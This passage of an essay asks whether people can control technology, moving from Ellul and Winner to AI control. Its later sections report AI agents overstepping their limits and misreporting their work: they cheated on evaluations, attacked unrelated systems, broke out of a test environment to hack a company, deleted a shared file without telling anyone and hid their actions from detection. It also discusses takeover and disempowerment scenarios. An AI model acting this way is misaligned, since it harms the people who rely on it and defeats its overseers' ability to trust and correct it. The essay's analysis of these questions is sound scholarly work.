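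Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that competitors who agree to slow down give customers less for their money, which breaks antitrust law. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. But a company that does so falls behind its competitors, so if the plaintiffs win, the law will forbid the safer option of slowing down together and permit the riskier one. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such an exemption.

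The obstacle here is a statute, which Congress could amend, though determinists might take this as proof that competition always wins. Some willingness to cooperate is also on record. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is how a player in the two-country game would behave if it trusted the inspectors. But the public statements have not visibly slowed development yet. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is for October, a month after Amodei's call.

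State laws are more modest and may last longer. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state. These laws should help people foresee what a model will do and correct it in time, but none of them forbids companies from building one.

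An actual refusal would need much more. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes one plan, in which governments would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chip production and restrict research that could undermine the limits. This would make AI more like the bomb, which depends on large plants, than like PGP. No government has adopted such a plan, so nobody knows whether rivals would keep to it.

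The plan would also have to deal with models that are already public. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers no longer control these models. The June order worked because Fable and Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If people had already downloaded copies, the order could not have recovered them.

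## Ellul and Winner on losing control while people still choose

Bans, pauses and subsidies usually concern one technology at a time. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought such decisions could succeed without changing the direction of technology as a whole. In his theory, people keep making choices but lose control through the way they choose. This does not require machines that act on their own or a ruler who forces technology on people.

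### Technique and its features

Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, wrote more about what he called *technique* than about machines. He defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, explain that this covers rules, procedures and institutions as well as objects. An assembly line, a filing system and an athlete's training plan are all technique. Every society has had some efficient methods, but Ellul thought modern societies were unusual because they deliberately look for the best method in every part of life.

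Fingerprinting illustrates the features Ellul attributed to technique. In the 1880s the Paris police began identifying repeat offenders by measuring parts of their bodies, such as the head and the left foot. Fingerprints were easier to record accurately, and within a few decades most police forces had switched to them. Ellul called this kind of choice *automatic*. An official signs the order, but once the methods have been compared, he only records which one works better, and a machine could do the same.

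Technique also grows by *self-augmentation*, in which each advance makes the next one possible and almost any trained person can achieve it. Once police forces had thousands of fingerprint cards, clerks could no longer find a match by hand. In the 1890s Edward Henry and two Indian colleagues, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, devised a way to sort the cards into 1,024 groups. Punched-card machines and computers later made even larger collections searchable. Ellul thought technique as a whole grew geometrically, because a discovery in one field has uses in several others. He cited the internal combustion engine, which led to both the car and the submarine.

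Techniques are also linked. A fingerprint is useless without trained officers, standard forms, a central registry and a fast way to send messages. Ellul concluded that people can't keep the techniques they like and drop the rest. He argued that a police force that wants to be sure of catching criminals has to watch everybody, since it can't know in advance who will commit a crime.

Technique then *spreads everywhere*, to other countries and to other parts of life. British officials in Bengal were taking fingerprints to prevent contract and pension fraud before Scotland Yard opened its fingerprint bureau in 1901. People now use fingerprints to unlock phones.

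Finally, technique becomes *autonomous* from morals and politics. Democracies and dictatorships adopt similar police methods because the same methods work for both. Anyone who objects to keeping records on innocent people is in effect asking the police to solve fewer crimes, and Ellul expected such objections to fail.

An objection of this kind succeeded in Britain. A 2001 law let the police keep DNA and fingerprints from people who had not been convicted. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the practice in 2008, Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the police deleted more than a million DNA profiles. The bigger database would probably have solved some more crimes, so efficiency can't explain the decision. A society that can limit a technique on moral grounds has some control over it, although Ellul could correctly answer that British police still use both techniques and that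 databases elsewhere kept growing.

### Why nobody steers

Hanks and Hanks explain why Ellul thought technology could serve some people's interests without those people directing it. Inventors, engineers, managers and officials each understand and control only a small part of the system. Governments have more power, but earlier technologies limit what they can sensibly do with it. For example, an underground railway no longer makes sense once people live in scattered houses far from shops and workplaces. Ellul also thought that when experts agree on a solution, politicians can either approve it or take the blame for choosing something that works less well.

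Ellul considered two ways technicians have tried to regain control. One is to build instruments that help people cope with their technical surroundings, such as the "thinking machines" of the 1950s, which could correct their own errors. Ellul replied that these only add a second layer of technique. The other is to give technology a new purpose. But technicians can design for a purpose only if they can measure it, so they include only the human needs they know how to measure. The new purpose then suits the techniques people already have. Ellul thought that humanists who hoped to guide technology by appealing to values nobody could measure had "no chance whatsoever of influencing technical evolution".

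The point about measurement is sound, but it applies mainly to goals that somebody wants to maximise. A society can also guide technology with prohibitions, which don't require it to measure what it is protecting. For example, British police did not need to measure the value of privacy to delete a file.

It is hard to say how strict a determinist Ellul was. In his last chapter he called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world. Yet he told his American readers that his forecast held only if "man does not pull himself together and assert himself" and no other decisive event intervened. He accepted that individuals act and have some inner freedom, but denied that their acts then influenced social, political or economic mechanisms. These statements are consistent if he meant that nobody was directing technology and ordinary reforms would not help, but a much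 larger change of heart might.

Ellul's last chapter also unintentionally provides a test of how far technique spreads, because it discusses forecasts for the year 2000 by American and Soviet scientists. A French weekly had published them in 1960, and Ellul took them seriously because of who had made them. The scientists expected all food to be synthetic, the world's population to quadruple and then stabilise, and societies to forbid natural reproduction in favour of artificial insemination from the "highest human types". The population roughly doubled, people still eat plants and animals, and no country has forbidden natural reproduction. These failures don't refute Ellul, since the forecasts were not his own, but some of the worst concerned eating and having children, where people had strong reasons of their own to prefer the old way.

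### Winner's three mechanisms

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner looked for the part of Ellul's claim that a sceptic could accept. He thought that people still direct technology, but not in the way they imagine. They imagine that a person has a purpose, picks a tool, uses it and then judges the result by the original purpose. In a large technical system, hardly anyone takes part in all these stages. Most people are consumers, who are involved only at the end, when they enjoy the product.

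Winner described three ways technology departs from people's purposes. The first is *drift*, the accumulation of unintended consequences. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and the herders soon bought their own. They could now round up all the reindeer in one operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, which became wild again. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles were also expensive to buy and run. Many families had to sell their animals and stop herding, and a society of rough equals quickly divided into winners and losers.

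The herders chose snowmobiles to make their work faster, and the snowmobiles did, but the herders did not choose the other effects. Pelto thought neither technology nor culture alone could explain what happened, since individual skill and character also affected who prospered.

Drift mainly deprives people of foresight. It also undermines a common theory of democracy, in which people who stand to lose from a change organise to oppose it. The families who lost their herds could not have organised beforehand, because they didn't know they would lose out.

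Winner added that this ignorance is partly deliberate. People expect a new technology to have benefits that nobody planned, and they would lose some of these if they insisted on knowing all the effects first. He called the result a "voluntary determinism". But a society can choose differently, as most do when they require companies to test medicines before selling them. Patients get new drugs later but are less likely to be harmed by them. A society can also stop trying to foresee effects. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, but stopped funding it in 1995.

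Winner's second mechanism is the *technological imperative*, which means that a technology works only if people supply the conditions it needs. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. A country that relies on electricity has to keep building enough power stations to meet demand, and anyone who objects seems to be against heating and light. New techniques can even create shortages, as heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts.

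This mechanism mostly removes the power to give a technology up, because people reorganise so much of their lives around it. Hughes's "momentum" describes much the same inertia. The mechanism also weakens the original choice, since the first people to welcome cars did not know that they were committing later generations to motorways.

The imperative is only conditional, however. It applies if people want cars, which it does not require, and they can usually satisfy it in several ways. In 1959 San Francisco's supervisors cancelled most of the freeways planned for the city. Residents kept driving, so those freeways were evidently not among the roads that cars needed.

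*Reverse adaptation*, Winner's third mechanism, happens when people change their ends to fit the means they have. In the 1970s, American university applicants took computer-marked multiple-choice tests. The tests required no writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers were unlikely to require it either. Schools had wanted a way to measure education, but they were starting to limit teaching to what the tests measured.

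In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test, the SAT. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, found that length alone predicted most of the marks in the sample essays he examined, which gave students a reason to write longer essays rather than better ones. The board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021. People had noticed the problem and tried to correct it, but the correction relied on another measurement that students could also adapt to.

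Reverse adaptation therefore threatens people's ability to correct a technology already in use. To see that something has gone wrong, they need a standard independent of the system. If they have come to judge schools by test scores, rising scores will look like success whatever the students have learned.

Winner thought that large organisations deliberately try to control the markets and political bodies that are supposed to control them. The Price-Anderson Act, an American law of 1957, may be an example, because it weakened a market check on nuclear power. According to Hanks and Hanks, full insurance against a major accident would have made nuclear power too expensive, so Congress limited what the operators would have to pay. But companies have asked governments for favours for centuries, and ordinary lobbying explains this case about as well as any theory of technology does.

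Winner, who did not think people were helpless, proposed that they sometimes disconnect from a system on purpose to find out what they depend on and whether they want it back. This would restore some foresight, and it assumes that people can still give up a technology for a while.

### Heidegger on how things appear

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger also thought that technology was more than a set of tools, but his claim was about how things appear to people in a technological age, not about what causes technical change. Swer summarises it as a "challenging-forth", a demand that nature show itself in a form people can exploit, as "standing-reserve". In one of Heidegger's examples, the engineers of a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine see the river as a supply of water pressure. Better regulation would not answer Heidegger's worry, because people would still see the river as a supply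 even if the plant were perfectly safe. He could likewise be right even if people had complete control over what they built, so his view is little help in deciding whether they have it.

### Whether technique is a thing

Critics accuse Ellul of *reification*, treating an abstraction as if it were a thing with powers of its own. He invited the charge by writing that technique has "its own substance" and a life that does not depend on human decisions. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, objects that technology is many methods, not a single block, and recommends trying to control it piece by piece. He thinks it is evident that everyone controls some particular technologies and that a few people in strategic positions have an important influence on how technology develops. A determinist who denies this also denies personal responsibility, and Buzzoni sees no proof that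 would justify doing so.

Winner defended Ellul by replying, as others have to the bicycle example, that the claim is about technology as a whole. Sociologists have reasoned this way since Émile Durkheim, who held that a society has characteristics of its own and is not just the sum of its members. A traffic jam is an ordinary example. It can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and no driver controls it.

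This defence shows that a whole can behave in a way that nobody chose, but not that technology does. We can explain the traffic jam by showing how one driver's braking makes the next driver brake. Ellul often gives no such explanation for technology and says only that individual freedom isn't visible at the most general level of analysis. But a decision that isn't visible at that level may still have changed the outcome.

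Winner made a similar complaint about people who describe technology as an evolutionary process. He said they begin with categories that leave out conscious human agents and then conclude that humans play hardly any part. He also thought Ellul was wrong to equate science with technique, to describe discovery as a smooth accumulation of details, and to treat inventing something as the same as putting it to use. Ellul's theory can still hold despite the first two mistakes, but the third matters for control, because after a discovery is made, a society can still decide not to use it.

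Winner's mechanisms are more convincing than Ellul's ensemble because each one describes what people do to produce the result. They buy something without knowing its effects, supply what it needs, or begin to judge it by its own standards. This kind of explanation does not require a thing called technique, and it suggests where people could intervene.

### Clean air and safer boilers

Environmental law is an obvious counterexample to Ellul's claim that technology is autonomous, which critics such as Joseph Pitt find counterintuitive. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* warned Americans about pesticides in 1962. Within about ten years the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency, strong laws on air and water pollution, and a ban on most uses of the insecticide DDT.

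Hanks and Hanks answer on Ellul's behalf that he never denied such victories, but thought the larger system limited what they could achieve. When emissions from power stations caused acid rain, people responded with more technique, by fitting scrubbers to chimneys and letting companies trade permits to pollute.

This reply makes Ellul's thesis much weaker. Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations fell by more than 90 per cent between 1990 and 2020. Fitting a scrubber corrects a technology, and that is one way to control it. If even this fall in emissions counts as support for the thesis, then people could show that they control technology only by abandoning it, and the thesis amounts to little more than a prediction that modern societies will stay technological.

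The reply does identify a real limit, though, because the laws made electricity cleaner without addressing how much of it people needed. People came closer to giving up a technology with DDT, but farmers mostly replaced it with other pesticides. Environmental regulation is therefore strong evidence that people can correct a technology, but much weaker evidence that they can do without one.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives a more ambitious answer to Ellul in books such as *Questioning Technology* (1999). He argues that the public can change what engineers count as efficient. One of his cases is the steamboat boiler. Explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers knew that thicker walls and better valves would make boilers safer, but owners did not want to pay for them. Congress did not impose effective rules until 1852. Manufacturers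 later took such standards for granted, and safety became part of what people meant by a boiler.

Efficiency is a comparison of what people get with what they put in, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding which costs to include and who bears them. This is a problem for Ellul because the choice he called automatic comes only after that decision, which is often political. Suppose a weak boiler costs $1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of exploding during its life, which would do $5,000 of harm to passengers. A strong boiler costs $1,300 and never explodes. The weak boiler is cheaper if its owner does not have to pay for the harm, but if the owner does have to pay, the weak boiler's expected cost rises to $1,500 and the strong one is cheaper.

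Feenberg also disputes the idea that consumers only receive what a system gives them. In the 1980s the French telephone service gave households free terminals, called Minitel, to look up phone numbers and other information. Users turned the network into a way to chat with strangers, which its planners had not intended.

These cases show that ordinary people can redesign a technology, but not that they usually do so in time. The boiler laws took 36 years. Ellul also doubted that citizens could take part intelligently, because each of them would need a complete and honest file on every issue. Steamboat passengers did not need one, since they could demand safer boilers without knowing any metallurgy. But the harm and its cause were obvious. Drift is harder to oppose because people don't yet know about the harm, and reverse adaptation is harder to oppose because they no longer see it as harm.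 A country or company that adopts the more expensive design alone can also lose out to competitors.

### Self-augmentation without a single set of values

The philosopher David Roden, in *In and Out of Control*, tries to rescue part of Ellul's theory by dividing it in two. One part defines the essence of technique as the pursuit of efficiency. The other describes the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Roden argues that the two parts conflict. For techniques to multiply as Ellul described, people must be able to repeat them in many settings. But a technique that people can move to a new setting is not tied to its original purpose. Roden bases this argument on Jacques Derrida's account of writing, in which people can repeat a sign in new contexts.

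Fingerprinting fits Roden's version better than Ellul's. Officials used it to hold people to contracts, detectives used it to catch burglars, and phone owners use it to stop other people, sometimes including the police, from reading their messages. Each use made others easier to develop, so the technique augmented itself. But it did not come with one set of values, and some of its uses work against each other.

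Roden concludes that technical processes may be as self-augmenting and uncontrollable as Ellul thought, but that there are no grounds for saying they prescribe particular values. This seems the most defensible form of the theory. Nobody can foresee or approve every use of a technique that anyone can copy and combine with others, so in that sense no one controls technology as a whole. But if technique does not prescribe values, a society can still judge the uses it examines by its own values.

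How much control this gives people depends on how many uses they can examine, and how quickly. Britain took eleven years to reverse its policy on innocent people's DNA, even with the help of a well-organised opposition and an international court. The AI researchers who warn of "gradual disempowerment" fear that such corrections will become too slow and too rare, even if no machine seizes power.

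## Whether humans can keep control of machines that act on their own

"Autonomous" has two meanings in this debate, and either can apply without the other. Ellul and Winner called technology autonomous when nobody steers its development as a whole. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts without waiting for a person's instructions.

Plastic waste escaped human control without any machine acting on its own. Manufacturers, shops and customers made billions of small decisions, and the waste built up, even in the deepest parts of the ocean, where nobody had decided to put it.

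People control implanted defibrillators fairly well, even though the devices act on their own. A defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and, if the rhythm becomes dangerous, gives an electric shock without anyone's approval. Regulators decide which models doctors may implant, and doctors adjust the settings. In 2007 the manufacturer Medtronic stopped selling a type of defibrillator wire that sometimes broke inside patients and set off needless shocks.

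Arguments about AI often switch from one meaning to the other. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, people may conclude that nobody can stop AI development, although the agent's makers can still switch it off and cancel the project. Others argue that competition prevents companies from slowing down, and then write as though the companies' systems will inevitably disobey them. Both arguments need a further premise, most likely that AI systems will take over the decisions through which people now steer technology, such as what to build and buy. Technology as a whole could then become autonomous because individual machines had become autonomous.

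### Machines that outrun their operators

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a talk titled "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He thought that machines able to learn would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

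Turing did not explain why a more intelligent machine would take control instead of continuing to work for people. His reference to Butler obscures this omission, because Butler's machines gained power through people's dependence on them and did not need intelligence. In a BBC broadcast the same year, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humans would still feel humbled as a species.

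The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but doubted that they would understand it in time. Just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car, an operator may notice a problem only after a faster machine has done its damage, even if the operator is more intelligent than the machine.

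An off switch is little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because his nerves don't tell him where his legs are.

People can lose control of a machine that isn't especially fast. Wiener imagined a factory that makes as many bottles as it can, whose owner goes bankrupt because news of the unsold bottles reaches him slowly and he learns six months too late that production should have stopped. As with technologies that become entrenched before people discover their consequences, the discovery comes too late, but over seconds or months instead of decades.

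If people can't intervene in time, the outcome depends on the goal they gave the machine at the start. Wiener warned that this goal had to be what they really wanted, not just "a colorful imitation of it". He was particularly afraid of machines that learned to fight nuclear wars. They would have to learn from war games, since humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to teach them. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points while destroying the country.

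Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and completely obedient, and he thought they could not have both. The comparison is doubtful because slaves had interests of their own before anyone enslaved them, whereas a machine gets its goals from the process that makes it. Its intelligence will conflict with its obedience only if that process gives it goals its makers did not intend, which is the same problem as Wiener's worry about purpose.

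I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes, went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good did not try to guess what principles they would use. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote this sentence often leave out the condition.

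The condition is nearly circular, because people would already need some control over the machine before they could trust its advice on how to control it. Good nevertheless began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines' takeover. He had come to believe in both kinds of autonomy, since he thought nobody could control either the race to build the machine or the machine itself.

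### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Wiener's best evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel thought Wiener had misunderstood what it showed.

The program chose between moves by giving each resulting position a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as the program's lead in pieces or the number of moves open to it, and each w is that feature's weight. Suppose the lead in pieces has a weight of 3 and each open move has a weight of 1. A move that wins a piece and leaves four open moves scores 7. A move that wins no piece and leaves six open moves scores 6, so the program takes the piece. The program also learned by adjusting its weights to fit what had happened in earlier games. If the weight on pieces fell to 1, the scores would become 5 and 6, and the program would not take the piece, although nobody had told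 it to make that change.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. He concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's article. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He thought that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. On this view, when the program did not take a piece, it was carrying out Samuel's intention that it should win.

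Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument didn't depend on its having one. Wiener said that people might fail to foresee or correct what a machine did, and this can happen even when the machine does exactly what they specified, as the bottle factory does. A programmer can also intend a program to win without knowing how it will do so.

Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified, and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". At that time, most programs still followed rules written by people.

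Developers of modern AI specify a training process instead of writing the rules themselves, and this process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Samuel chose the features his program could consider, so he could read the weights and see roughly why it preferred one move to another, but nobody chooses the features in a large neural network. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that engineers therefore can't take such a network apart or modify it piece by piece, as they can with nearly everything else they build.

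Researchers partly understand these networks, so Erden goes too far in calling them totally incomprehensible. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern inside a Claude model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But researchers still can't explain most of what a model does.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in may still be true, if "put in" includes the training process and training data taken from a large part of the internet. But the claim no longer offers much reassurance, because a model's behaviour follows from what its training rewarded, which can differ from what anyone intended. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took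 steps to conceal this or avoid detection.

The computers in these cases were working normally, so the cases do not fit what Samuel presumably meant by a malfunction, which was an occasional fault in the equipment. If every unwanted action counts as a malfunction, no evidence could contradict him. METR's list does not show how common such incidents are, since it leaves out the occasions when agents did as they were told. One of Samuel's points still supports the case for human control. If a model's behaviour comes from its training, developers can change the behaviour by changing the training.

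### Losing control to obedient machines

People might also lose control to machines that never disobey them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this possibility to a wide audience with his April 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted a passage he had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. The passage had impressed him before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a reader of Ellul who had killed three people with homemade bombs.

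In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better than their own. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and turning off the machines would amount to suicide. This happens without machines seizing power or people deliberately handing it over. The argument is Butler's argument about dependence, applied to judgement as well as labour. Joy himself mostly feared things that could copy themselves, such as robots and engineered organisms, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

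But depending on something is not the same as losing control of it. People in cities can't live without piped water, yet the pipes go on serving them, and they can vote out a council that lets the supply fail. The argument also needs a reason why a system would stop serving the people who depend on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, provide one, in six steps:

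1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy and make other deliberate choices, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already gain by doing things that are bad for people, and AI will help them do so more effectively.
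5. Failures spread from one system to another. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for instance, and use the influence to gain more wealth.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In an economy that needs workers, people can strike or resign, and they spend their wages on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. If AI did almost all the work, most people would have no labour to withhold and no wages to spend. The government could support them, but they would then depend on its willingness to continue.

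Governments need people too, both as taxpayers and as officials and soldiers who will carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament that an automated force might have carried out, and the coup collapsed within days.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by the output of AI to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and therefore needs less from its citizens. Many rentier states are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its citizens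 less. But every oil state has still needed human officials and soldiers, so these cases don't test the full argument.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. An idea that killed its believers therefore tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce much of what people read and also write for each other, ideas could spread widely even if they benefit no humans.

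All of this could happen even if every AI system did what it was told. Suppose a hundred companies each had an AI manager that did exactly what its shareholders asked. If each manager replaced the staff to save money, together they would eliminate the wages that gave most people their influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system pursue its owner's goals would not solve the problem. Technology as a whole could escape human control even while someone controlled each machine.

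At first, the shareholders would probably still be in charge, so some people would be losing control to other people. But shareholders who overruled a more capable manager would lose money to those who didn't, and competition would push them to stop interfering. The later steps of the argument therefore rely on the same premise as the Mechanize essay, that rivals can't agree to hold back.

### Whether people would resist

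In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. Their feedback loops all make the danger worse, and none provokes a reaction that reduces it.

People have often reacted this way. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did. Countries also differ in how they protect workers and regulate companies, so Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

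The objection is fair, because a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But Jedlička's examples also show that resistance depends on leverage. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines spread anyway. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed people to write scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes will lose this power as AI improves. Resistance would then work best in the early years, when people have the most leverage, though they would also have the least evidence of harm at that point.

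Jedlička also complains that Kulveit and colleagues simply assume security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolution. That is fair, although saying they could not would be just as much of an assumption. Jedlička does not predict that resistance would succeed and accepts that people might still lose control permanently.

Others blame the economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that serves growth at people's expense. They recommend limiting resource use, and they favor AI tools that people direct, rather than agents that act for them. If they are right, the danger comes from goals that people chose and could change, which contradicts the autonomy thesis. Those goals could be hard to change, though, because a country that gave up growth would still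 have rivals that had not, and governments seek military power under every economic system.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz accepts the argument for gradual disempowerment but thinks other disasters could come earlier and faster, especially if developers fail to control the first superintelligent systems. How likely that failure is depends partly on how well developers control the systems they have now.

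### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cases in which models cheated by completing a task in a way they were not supposed to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports such cases in every one of the institute's capability tests. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked computer systems unrelated to the task. According to CyberScoop, the models did not admit to cheating while doing it, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

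The most serious known case happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents were autonomous in the engineer's sense, but as far as anyone has reported, they were trying to get a better score, which makes them more like Wiener's bottle factory than like the machines that Turing expected to take control.

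In December the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

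| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent could partly be due to chance, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

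These differences are a problem for strict determinism. If technology followed its own logic and human choices made no important difference, companies using similar methods at about the same time, under similar competitive pressure, should have produced models that behaved similarly. Instead, one model cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers suspect the developers' training methods. That finding counts against the explanation that the models were at different points on the same path, with cheating rising or falling automatically as models become more capable. Google's results point the same way, since two of its models were more than 50 percentage points apart.

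Such details matter for predictions about control, because whether people can rely on a machine depends on them. A determinist might also reply that they don't matter, just as Edison's particular light bulb didn't matter to the arrival of electric light, but that reply works only for predictions about which capabilities will exist.

Competition could still eliminate the better-behaved models if cheating made the others look more productive, but so far it has not. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which remain competitive. When customers can see that an agent has deleted their colleagues' files, they have good reason to avoid it.

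The results do not show that any developer can get the rate down to zero. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in use as in the tests, it would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. Newer models also don't always behave better. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that an earlier version of Astra attacked systems without permission more often than two older OpenAI models did. Those attacks were simulated, and AISI had turned off a safeguard that normally blocks them. The two sets of tests measure different things, so they don't show whether OpenAI corrected the fault.

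### How much of the safety comes from weakness

A model that sometimes cheats is dangerous only if it can do serious damage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report raised its rating for risks of this kind from very low to low.

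METR reviewed that judgement in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

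Safety that depends on the models' limited abilities does not last if they keep improving, and it does not show whether they would obey people once they could do more harm. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may not have long to find out. Even if models cheat no more often than they do now, more capable ones could do more harm each time.

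Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported. His reason was that training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In 2019 he had described a slower failure, which *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* cites as a forerunner of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues.

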